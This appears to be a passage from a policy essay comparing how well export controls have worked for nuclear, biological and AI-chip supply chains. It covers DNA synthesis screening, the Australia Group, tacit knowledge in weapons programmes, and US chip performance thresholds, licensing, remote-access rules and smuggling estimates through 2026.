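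The United States then tried to use its research budget to encourage screening. A White House framework published in April 2024 would have required federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen their orders, starting on 26 April 2025. Nine days after that date, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. In July, the administration's AI Action Plan called for a similar requirement, under which institutions with federal research money would have to use companies that screen orders and verify customers. It also proposed a way for DNA companies to share information about suspicious customers. The 90-day deadline passed in August without a new version of the framework.

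A funding condition does not bind a buyer who has no federal grant. Two later proposals would put the duty on the seller instead. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require companies supplying certain synthetic DNA in the EU to screen it. Early in 2026, US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department write similar rules. Such rules would apply to domestic as well as foreign customers so, unlike export licences, they could reach a domestic buyer like Aum Shinrikyo.

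## Why export controls did less in biology

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group stopped selling the facilities that a bomb programme most needed. The Australia Group has achieved nothing comparable in biology, where its members approve nearly every export application. When Switzerland refused to sell Iraq large fermenters in the 1980s, Iraq used equipment it already had instead.

Sastry and colleagues used four properties to explain why compute is governable. Those properties, together with agreement among suppliers, help explain why export controls did less in biology than for nuclear materials. Their paper did not rate nuclear or biological goods, so these ratings are rough judgements based on the history of the two regimes.

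| Test | Nuclear goods | Biological goods |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High for reactors and large plants, low for a small centrifuge plant | Low |
| Excludability | High for fissile material, falling for basic centrifuges | Low once someone has shared a sample or published a method |
| Quantifiability | High | Low for organisms, moderate for equipment |
| Concentrated supply | High in the 1970s, lower now | Low |
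| Agreement on whom to refuse | Moderate, with safeguards as a common standard | High among members, but major producers are outside |

Biology scores worse on the first four tests. On the fifth, the Australia Group's members agree more easily than the nuclear suppliers do, so a lack of political will among them is unlikely to explain the weaker results.

### Counting something that grows

IAEA inspectors check a nuclear plant much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

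unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of enriched uranium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find 85 kg, the operator has to explain the missing 5 kg. Measurement errors make the result less certain in large plants, but uranium does not increase by itself, so a shortfall is still evidence that material is missing.

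Tracking quantities doesn't work for microbes because they reproduce. A laboratory can receive one vial, ship one vial and still have as much as it chooses to grow. A thief can take a sample without leaving a lasting shortfall. Thirty doublings multiply a population about a billionfold, so the amount a buyer imports does not limit the amount it can have later.

Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist who studies biological weapons, puts this difference at the centre of his work. In Rorotoko's *Living Weapons* (2009), he traces many of the security problems of biological weapons to the fact that they consist of living organisms or come from them, unlike nuclear and chemical weapons. (Toxins are a partial exception. They are not alive and cannot reproduce, so a limit on quantity does restrict a buyer who lacks the organism that makes them.)

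Reproduction also makes a single mistake by a supplier much more serious. Suppose licensing officers fail to stop one illicit purchase in twenty. A buyer who needs 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and can get only a kilogram at a time, would have to make about 500 attempts, and most of the failures would alert somebody. Getting a single culture would take about 20 attempts, and the buyer would not need a supplier again. Nobody sells highly enriched uranium this way, but the example shows why a nuclear regime can still work when it misses a small share of purchases, while a biological one would fail.

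Many of the listed organisms also occur in nature, where no exporter controls them. Only two materials matter in practice for a nuclear weapon, whereas the Australia Group lists more than a hundred human and animal pathogens and toxins. Even that list may be incomplete. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz 2004) reports that some of the agents that Iraq and the Soviet Union chose surprised American experts.

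### Ordinary equipment and many sellers

Nuclear suppliers also had trouble with dual-use goods. The inverters Pakistan bought and the flow-forming machines Iraq bought had ordinary industrial uses, and for years hardly anyone controlled them. But both countries wanted them for enrichment plants, which very few civilian businesses need.

Chyba argues in *Biotechnology and the Challenge to Arms Control* that IAEA inspection can work reasonably well because a nuclear weapons programme has to pass through a few industrial bottlenecks, such as enrichment or reprocessing, unless it steals its material. He finds the bottlenecks in biology far less severe and expects technical progress to widen the difference.

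Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biosecurity researcher at George Mason University, agrees that biology has no equivalent of the nuclear fuel cycle. In her reply to Eden, Egert and colleagues, who reviewed her book on biological weapons programmes in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), she writes that nearly every part of such a programme can have a legitimate scientific or pharmaceutical purpose. Several attempts to draw a satisfactory line between civil and weapons work had failed.

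The plants also differ in cost. Koblentz cites estimates by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment of about $10 million for a simple fermentation plant and hundreds of millions for a plant that makes fissile material. Kemp puts the cost of a small centrifuge plant at $20 million, which would close most of that gap. If he is right, the larger difference is that a fermentation plant can be explained as a civilian facility.

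Licensing officers therefore struggle to tell weapons programmes from honest buyers. If one of 1,000 applications for fermenters came from a weapons programme, officers who recognised a guilty buyer 90% of the time and wrongly suspected 5% of honest ones would flag about 50 honest buyers and probably the guilty one. Even that accuracy would be impressive given how little information they have. Refusing all the flagged applications would deny equipment to dozens of vaccine makers, breweries and universities, while approving them all would make the screening useless.

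Wrongly refusing an export also does more harm in biology, because the goods save lives. Chyba wrote that infectious disease was killing about 14 million people a year, most of them in developing countries, and compared this with the five people who died in the 2001 anthrax attacks. Much of the world would see a policy that seriously slowed medical biotechnology as sacrificing actual lives to prevent hypothetical deaths. In October 2005, an African meeting adopted the Kampala Compact, which called it "illegitimate" to address biological weapons without also addressing infectious disease.

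A small group of suppliers also could not have controlled the trade for long. In 1975, seven governments represented nearly all the advanced nuclear exporters. Biotechnology, by contrast, was spreading because governments everywhere wanted it. Singapore called it the "fourth pillar" of its economy, India claimed 96 biotechnology companies, and Pakistan's atomic energy commission was offering to train biologists from other Muslim countries. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, criticized American policy for still relying too often on the control methods of Cold War nuclear non-proliferation while the industry grew rapidly in China and India.

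Another reason suppliers could not hold the technology back, according to Chyba and Greninger's *Biotechnology and Bioterrorism* (2004), is that most advances come from open academic and commercial research, not military programmes, and researchers publish them. Governments had created nuclear knowledge in secret and could release it piece by piece, as the United States did after 1953, but biologists had no such secrets to begin with.

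### Would inspectors have made the difference?

The nuclear regime also had the IAEA's support, which may explain its success better than any property of uranium. We could test this by imagining each field with the other's institutions.

Without inspectors, nuclear suppliers could not have made full-scope safeguards a condition of sale. They would have had to judge each buyer's intentions, as Australia Group members do, and every reactor export would have carried the kind of risk Canada took when it supplied a reactor to India.

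But even without inspections, suppliers could have refused to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants. South Korea gave up buying a French reprocessing plant because of American pressure, not inspections, and inspectors in Iraq missed the secret programme. Nuclear controls would have been weaker without inspections, but they would still have kept important goods from buyers who could not make them.

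A draft from 2001 shows how inspection might have worked in biology. Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* summarises the compromise text that Tibor Tóth of Hungary, who chaired the negotiations, proposed that April, three months before the United States rejected the project. Governments would have had to declare the biodefence and biotechnology facilities that could most easily be diverted to weapons work. Inspectors would have visited randomly chosen declared sites to check the declarations. They could also have investigated a suspect site at short notice, declared or not.

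This would have given a licensing officer more to rely on than a buyer's written promise. The officer could have asked whether the buyer's government had declared the vaccine plant and whether inspectors had found anything odd there. Inspectors could have asked why a plant had more capacity than its products required, much as UN inspectors asked Iraq about its surplus nutrients in 1995. Still, they could not have accounted for microbes by quantity, and a clean report on a vaccine plant would have given less assurance than one on a reactor. Chyba doubts that inspections would succeed against small-scale genetic engineering but thinks they are worthwhile for large production programmes.

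Ouagrham-Gormley expects more from inspection because she thinks it can disrupt a weapons program as well as detect one. Managers who fear a visit have to scatter their staff and restrict what each person knows, which damages the science. She prefers the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, to the IAEA as a model because OPCW inspectors, as biological inspectors would, have to deal with materials that many civil industries use.

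Many countries make dual-use chemicals, yet governments agreed to inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Dual use and widespread production therefore cannot fully explain why biology has no inspectors. According to MIT Technology Review, the negotiators worked under a kind of golden rule, because every government had to accept the intrusions it wanted to impose on others while protecting its own industrial and security secrets. The United States had a lot to protect, since it had a large drug industry and a biodefence programme.

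But the difficulty of accounting for microbes also gave governments less reason to agree to inspections. An inspector can weigh a chemical and compare the result with the records, but cannot do this for microbes, so inspections would have offered governments less security for the same intrusion. Inspections would probably have narrowed the gap between the two regimes, especially for large state programmes such as the Soviet one, but not closed it.

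### How many buyers were there?

Biological attacks are rare, but export controls may not be the reason. For groups without state backing, Chyba lists the 2001 anthrax letters, a non-lethal food poisoning by a religious community in Oregon in 1984, and Aum Shinrikyo's failed attempts. Al-Qaeda also had a programme, but public evidence suggests it was more aspirational than effective. Chyba and Greninger ask how far this record reflects a lack of motive rather than a lack of means, and recommend research on the question.

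Biological attacks were already rare before the Australia Group adopted its first biological controls in December 1991. Two of Chyba's three cases came afterwards, both in member countries. The numbers are far too small to show that the controls made no difference, but they show no sign of an effect.

States have had their own reasons not to want biological weapons. Koblentz argues that these weapons do not deter enemies as nuclear ones do. Deterrence requires a government to let its enemy know what it has, but an enemy that knows the details of a biological arsenal can prepare its doctors and hospitals, which makes an attack much less effective. Military planners also dislike a weapon whose effects come late, depend on the weather and may reach their own troops. No supplier had refused Britain or the United States anything when they gave up their offensive programmes, which ended in the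 1950s and in 1969 respectively, according to *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview.

Philip Egert, who reviewed Ouagrham-Gormley's book, points out that terrorists can usually do more damage, sooner, by conventional means. Western officials may even have increased the demand for biological weapons. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that the group became interested in them because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

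Low demand makes the two regimes harder to compare. A lack of buyers is not evidence that the Australia Group's controls worked, but it also gave the group fewer chances to succeed. The records of some states that sought nuclear weapons show what they tried to buy and failed to get. Similar evidence from a biological programme would be the best support for the Australia Group, but there is very little so far.

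### The skill that written instructions leave out

Biological weapons may also have been rare because they are much harder to make than the availability of the goods suggests. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues this in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, an article she later expanded into a book of the same name. She draws on interviews that she and a colleague conducted with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, technicians and managers. In her view, their main difficulty was tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn through practice and teaching rather than from written instructions.

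She gives an example from physics in the podcast interview. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported such good measurements of sapphire's quality that Western colleagues suspected them of inventing the results. The method involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a Russian scientist visited a British laboratory and showed that he greased the thread with oil from his own skin, while the British had used animal grease. Even after this demonstration, the British took about a year to match his results.

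Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this sort of skill matters even more in biology, because living material reacts to small differences in handling and surroundings, and experience with one organism helps little with another. American weapons scientists told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough. At Vector, a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s, excellent civilian virologists needed about five years, even though experienced weapons scientists from another institute trained them.

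Organisation could make things worse, as it did in all five of the programmes she studied:

- The United States spent nearly three decades building a complete research, production and testing system but never made a biological weapon that suited its armed forces. The programme had low priority, poor coordination and no powerful manager to defend it.
- The Soviet Union had a 20-year head start but was at about the American level by the 1960s. In its last two decades, the programme expanded enormously and still failed to produce weapons based on genetically engineered agents. Secrecy and political interference divided the work, and some staff faked results.
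- Iraq began with a reasonable scientific base, then replaced many of its professional scientists with party loyalists.
- South Africa's programme was free of political and military interference, and its director used that freedom to enrich himself.
- Aum Shinrikyo moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons and lost some of its skills in the process.

*Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan, also concludes that a militarily useful weapon is "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure".

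The Biological Weapons Convention contributed to these failures by driving the later state programmes into secrecy, which forced managers to keep scientists apart and hire for loyalty. Ouagrham-Gormley therefore credits the convention with an effect even though it has no inspectors. If so, the treaty, rather than export controls, accounts for some of the scarcity of biological weapons.

#### How much the failures prove

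Jacques Hymans, another reviewer, objects that Ouagrham-Gormley never says clearly enough what counts as success. An army wants a predictable weapon that spares its own troops, and a programme can fail by that standard while becoming extremely dangerous. He cites the accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979, which in his view might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the city. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that an accident is not a weapon, and that by a weapon she means a device that can cause mass casualties when someone delivers it. Her definition suits the state programmes, but Hymans's worry still applies to a group that does not care about military usefulness.

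Hymans also doubts that South Africa failed. Its programme had the task of supplying weapons for assassinations, and death squads used them extensively.

Chyba objects that automation is reducing the need for tacit knowledge in biology. By his account, the speed of DNA synthesis rose more than 500-fold between 1990 and 2000, and undergraduates at a ten-week event in 2004 did work that a senior observer called world-class. Lynn Eden, who introduces the reviews, asks whether Ouagrham-Gormley's argument will hold for gene editing, which became much easier after 2012. Ouagrham-Gormley answers that success still depends on teams who build their skills over years. Her case studies cannot settle the question, because all five programmes had ended by the mid-1990s.

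#### What this means for a regime that controls goods

Tacit knowledge is a barrier in the nuclear field too. In the podcast interview, Ouagrham-Gormley cites research from the 1990s in which American weapons scientists said that a civilian physicist needed five to ten years to become a nuclear weapons physicist. But she counts both material and knowledge as barriers to nuclear weapons, and only knowledge as a barrier to biological ones. A nuclear supplier who refuses a sale raises the material barrier, but refusing to sell a fermenter does not raise the knowledge barrier, which matters most in biology. Tacit knowledge therefore helps explain why weak controls did not lead to more biological weapons, but not why the controls were weak.

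The most useful part of the Australia Group's rules may be the part on technology, which covers training and consulting. Vector had teachers, and learned in five years what the Americans had taken about twenty to work out on their own. The two programmes differed in many other ways, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much foreign experts help, but Iraq's centrifuge programme also made little progress until German experts arrived. Teaching is much harder to license than equipment, however, because customs officers cannot inspect what a visiting scientist knows.

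Governments have tried to control this knowledge by other means. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not take jobs in Iran or North Korea. Ouagrham-Gormley, who at first thought this sensible, later concluded that it could backfire where the knowledge belonged to a team, because funding the whole team to work on the same organisms preserved its weapons skills.

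### What the controls still do

Chyba and Greninger warn against the "silver bullet fallacy", the belief that a measure is not worth taking unless it solves the whole problem. They would maintain and extend the Australia Group's standards, though they expect such steps to have only limited impact.

The controls can cause some delay, because a buyer who cannot get a machine from one country has to find another seller, adapt other equipment or build a substitute. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right about how fragile this work is, an interruption could delay a programme by more than the time it takes to find a replacement. She describes a civil laboratory that always bought from the same supplier because small differences between batches could ruin its results. A weapons programme that had to keep changing suppliers might have the same problem. This is only an inference, and Iraq's response to the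 Swiss refusal suggests the effect can be small.

The warning that export controls provide is probably more valuable. According to Brockmann, Australia Group members hold an Information Exchange at their meetings, where they discuss particular countries and share assessments of risk and of trends in illicit purchasing. A government may become suspicious of an order that looked harmless once it learns of similar orders elsewhere. Even approved sales leave records, as Iraq discovered in 1995. Governments also need precise intelligence to intercept illicit shipments at sea or in port, as Chyba points out, and licensing files are one source of it.

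Alexander Montgomery, who also reviewed Ouagrham-Gormley's book, takes the idea of warning further and suggests that, if biological weapons are so difficult, it might be better to let hostile governments waste money on them and watch what they do. He recalls that the United States allowed a sale of lasers to Iran in the late 1970s, knowing that Iran was exploring laser enrichment of uranium, because officials thought the method would not work. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this is too risky in biology, where American intelligence has a poor record and a method that fails in one place may succeed in another. A licensing system avoids some of that risk, because officials can refuse the sale and still learn that somebody wanted the goods.

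Export law also makes prosecution easier. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, whether a culture is a weapon depends on what its owner intends to do with it. Hymans finds it amazing that a legal definition should depend on whether the owner's lawyers can think of another excuse. Under export law, shipping a listed item without a licence is an offence whatever the purpose, so American officials could penalise Thomas Butler for sending plague bacteria to Tanzania without showing that anyone intended harm. Brockmann describes a separate Enforcement Exchange where customs officers, prosecutors and intelligence officials from the member states compare such cases and their detection methods. However, the defendant is usually the exporter, because a court in a member state can rarely reach the foreign buyer.

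## 2022 to 2026: export controls on AI chips

Companies in several countries contribute to making a frontier AI chip, and some steps have only one supplier. The first step is making lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. The finest circuits need ASML's machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. TSMC uses these machines to manufacture processors designed by Nvidia and other firms. Each processor starts as a die, a small rectangle cut from a silicon wafer. A packaging plant then joins the die to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply it with data quickly. Data centre operators install the finished chips by the thousand.

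| Step | Leading firm | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All |
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | Well over half of the AI computing power sold |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 70% of contract chipmaking, nearly all frontier AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | 60% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Most |
| Data centres | Amazon (United States) | 30% of the cloud market |

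The percentages for fabrication, memory and data centres are rounded 2025 estimates from the market research firms TrendForce, Counterpoint and Synergy. Together, four governments could cut off almost any country's supply of new frontier chips. Control is harder at the end of the supply chain, because many companies run data centres and customers can rent computing power from them without importing chips.

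### A control list based on arithmetic

BIS, the US licensing office, brought advanced AI chips under control on 7 October 2022. It wanted to keep China from using them to design weapons, plan military operations and run surveillance systems, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The nuclear trigger list names kinds of equipment, whereas the chip rule sets a number, now known as total processing performance (TPP):

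TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. A chip can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length gives about the same score for either. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 312 × 16, or 4,992. At 8 bits it does 624 trillion, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800. The A100's successor, the H100, scores 989 × 16, or 15,824.

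The 2022 rule covered a powerful chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, since training a large model means linking thousands of chips. Nvidia slowed the H100's data link without reducing its processing power and sold the result in China as the H800. Gregory Allen told a House committee that Nvidia had developed the H800 specifically to comply with the rule. The H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the models that made it famous largely on H800s and another legal chip, the H20.

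In October 2023, BIS dropped the link test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have combined many small chips, each below the threshold. The revised list has two tiers:

- The upper tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- The lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

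Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the export-control thresholds. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, just under the lower tier's threshold of 2,400. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of 2.9, too low to be controlled under the alternative test.

| Chip | Calculation | TPP | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
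|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Exempt (slower link) | Controlled |
| H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Exempt | Exempt |

MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) gives the same scores, rounded to 2,400 for the H20 and 15,800 for the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory.

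The H20 is more capable than its score suggests. Its memory is faster than the H100's, which helps when running a trained model, and neither TPP nor density measures memory. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) credits BIS for substantially revising its thresholds within a year, which is quick for a regulator. But engineers can use a published threshold to work out exactly how much to cut a chip's specifications, and Nvidia had a new chip for China soon after each rule.

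The licensing rules for a listed chip depended on its destination. BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to export upper-tier data centre chips to China. It also began to require licences for many other countries through which chips might reach China, but presumed that it would approve them. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary faced the same presumption of refusal as its parent. Exporters of lower-tier chips to China only had to notify BIS and wait 25 days for an objection.

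### Reaching foreign factories

Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule covering only exports from the United States would miss many shipments. The foreign direct product rule covers such shipments by applying US law to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. In 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used it to stop foreign firms from making chips for the Chinese technology company Huawei (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). The 2022 controls extended the rule to advanced AI chips in general. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which extended the controls to South Korean memory makers.

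The rule works only while foreign manufacturers need American inputs, and a government may resent having its companies regulated from Washington. The United States therefore negotiated controls on chipmaking machines with the Netherlands and Japan, whose firms ASML and Tokyo Electron compete with American toolmakers. The Dutch had already kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China. In 2023, both governments began to require licences for less advanced equipment too, including some of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, though neither named China in its rules.

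The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, already gave countries a way to agree on such controls, and its common list of dual-use goods includes electronics. But it decides by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a new control, and its founding document says that it is not directed against any state. Reaching consensus would also have been slow, and BIS argued that even a six-month delay before its 2022 rule took effect would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chipmaking equipment.

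The resulting national rules partly match, but there is no common text and no duty to consult before approving an export that another government has refused. In December 2025, the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure AI supply chains that Japan, South Korea and Britain have joined, but it has no control list. Congress may prefer to pressure allies. The Match Act, a bill that would tighten the controls on chipmaking tools, would allow time to negotiate with allies, then require the US government to impose the controls on their companies even if the allies had not agreed.

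### A worldwide rule that never took effect

In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have covered chip exports to the whole world. It divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners could trade freely. Most other countries could buy chips up to a limit on total computing power, with easier terms for data centres that BIS had approved in advance. The third group, which included China, Russia and North Korea, could expect refusal. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced models if their developers kept the weights private and training had used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of computation.

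The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. It had never been enforced, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### The H20 and the H200

US policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025, the government required Nvidia to get a licence to sell its H20 chip there. In August, it granted one in return for 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that another law bars BIS from charging fees for licences. Some former officials worried that Washington was trading security decisions for money or concessions. In July, BIS had also lifted a licence requirement on chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American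 firms.

In December 2025, President Trump went further and approved sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their chips, and shipments of any product to China may not exceed half of those to the United States. An independent American laboratory tests samples, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The review covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan pass through the country on their way to China, and the government collects a 25% tariff when they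 arrive. Taxing the chips as imports also seems to avoid the Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 21 licences for 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips, out of more than 3.4 million requested. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh reported these figures, which come from a House committee, in *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). Tencent's allocation was 150,000 and Alibaba's was 75,000. The approved chips had about as much total processing performance (TPP) as 5.9 million H20s.

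Most of the H200s seem not to have reached the buyers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not let them in, and that several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion of them and related products in the previous quarter.

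China's reluctance is hard to interpret. Chris McGuire, who argues for keeping the controls, wrote in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips. But Beijing then held back the better chips too. It may have been holding out for even better ones, but a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers now seems to be at least part of the reason.

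### Remote access and location

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in a data centre abroad. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress estimates that such access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

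On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule requiring a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that will give companies headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100s, a very small cluster by current standards. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. It also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. The rule followed scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

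The reaction suggests that remote access mattered a good deal. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China". The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies thought the rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue the following year. Nvidia, however, said other customers would take up the supply.

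Congress wants to prevent the president from changing some of these controls. In January 2026, a House committee voted 42–2 for a bill on chip exports that the White House's AI adviser opposed, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add three measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Maggie Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* lists them as the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a means of detecting whether exported chips have been diverted. None of the three had yet become law.

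A server at a known location could check where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. The reply cannot travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since announced that some of its foreign cloud customers will have to run software that can track its processors.

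The bill allows on-site audits as an alternative. The government would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections. The post argues that they should be random or at very short notice, because an owner who is warned can move things before the auditors come. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues more broadly that export controls on chips depend on someone being able to verify the end use, detect diversion through third countries and stop remote access, but provide no way to do so.

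### How many chips got through

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. It relied largely on press reports and other public evidence. If they were all H100s, 140,000 chips would have the processing performance of about 935,000 H20s, so a modest amount of smuggling can offset much of the effect of the controls' performance thresholds.

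Court cases confirm that the trade is large, but they don't show how large. In November 2025, US prosecutors charged a group with sending chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026, they charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight networks with deals of more than $100 million each. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that in May 2026 the Senate passed his bill to pay informants 10% to 30% of the resulting fines.

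The largest known leak was of processor dies that Huawei ordered from TSMC through shell companies, not of smuggled Nvidia chips. The Institute for Progress puts the number of dies at over two million, and McGuire puts it at nearly three million in 2023 and 2024. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so three million would be enough for 1.5 million chips. TSMC, the manufacturer the controls most depended on, did not know, or did not find out, who its customer was, and Khan's suppliers in Europe had been in much the same position.

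Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November 2026 that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which have never been legal to export to China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical "fingerprints" of Blackwell hardware in leading Chinese open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. These fingerprints may show which chips trained a model, but not where the chips were. A model trained on Blackwells rented in Malaysia before the new rule would have the same fingerprints as one trained on smuggled chips.

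### Who has the compute

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million. The projection uses data from the research firm SemiAnalysis and leaves out smuggled chips and rented computing power. China's total consists of 790,000 A800s (slowed-down A100s) and H800s, 1.9 million H20-class chips, and 1.9 million Huawei Ascends.

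The number of AI chips in China overstates its computing power, because most of them are weak. By processing performance, the H20s are equivalent to about 285,000 H100s, and the A800s and H800s to between 250,000 and 790,000, depending on the mix. DeepSeek's researchers found that the Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. The older 910B has one die instead of two, so it presumably performs about half as well as the 910C. On these assumptions, China's whole stock was equivalent to between 1.1 and 2.2 million H100s. If all the H200-class chips that BIS had licensed by May 2026 had arrived, they would have added 40% to 80% to that stock, far more than the median estimate of a year's smuggling, which equals 6% to 13% of it.

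Even this may overstate China's position. The projection includes 1.9 million Huawei Ascend chips over two years, which is hard to reconcile with other figures for 2025. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, and people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000.

In the CSIS analysis, Barath Harithas doubts that national chip totals decide much. He thinks it matters more whether China can put enough chips in one place for at least one company to match the leading American laboratories. He thought China could already assemble 100,000 chips, the size of the largest American training cluster at the time, and perhaps keep up as clusters grew to several hundred thousand. He expects it to fall behind by about 2030, when a single frontier model may need millions of chips.

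According to McGuire's figures, the computing power used for a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, or nearly 18-fold every two years. If that growth continues, a stockpile of chips that is adequate now will soon be too small, and the controls will matter more. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint, which is better evidence that the controls hurt the company than any estimate by their supporters.

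### Chinese chips and lithography

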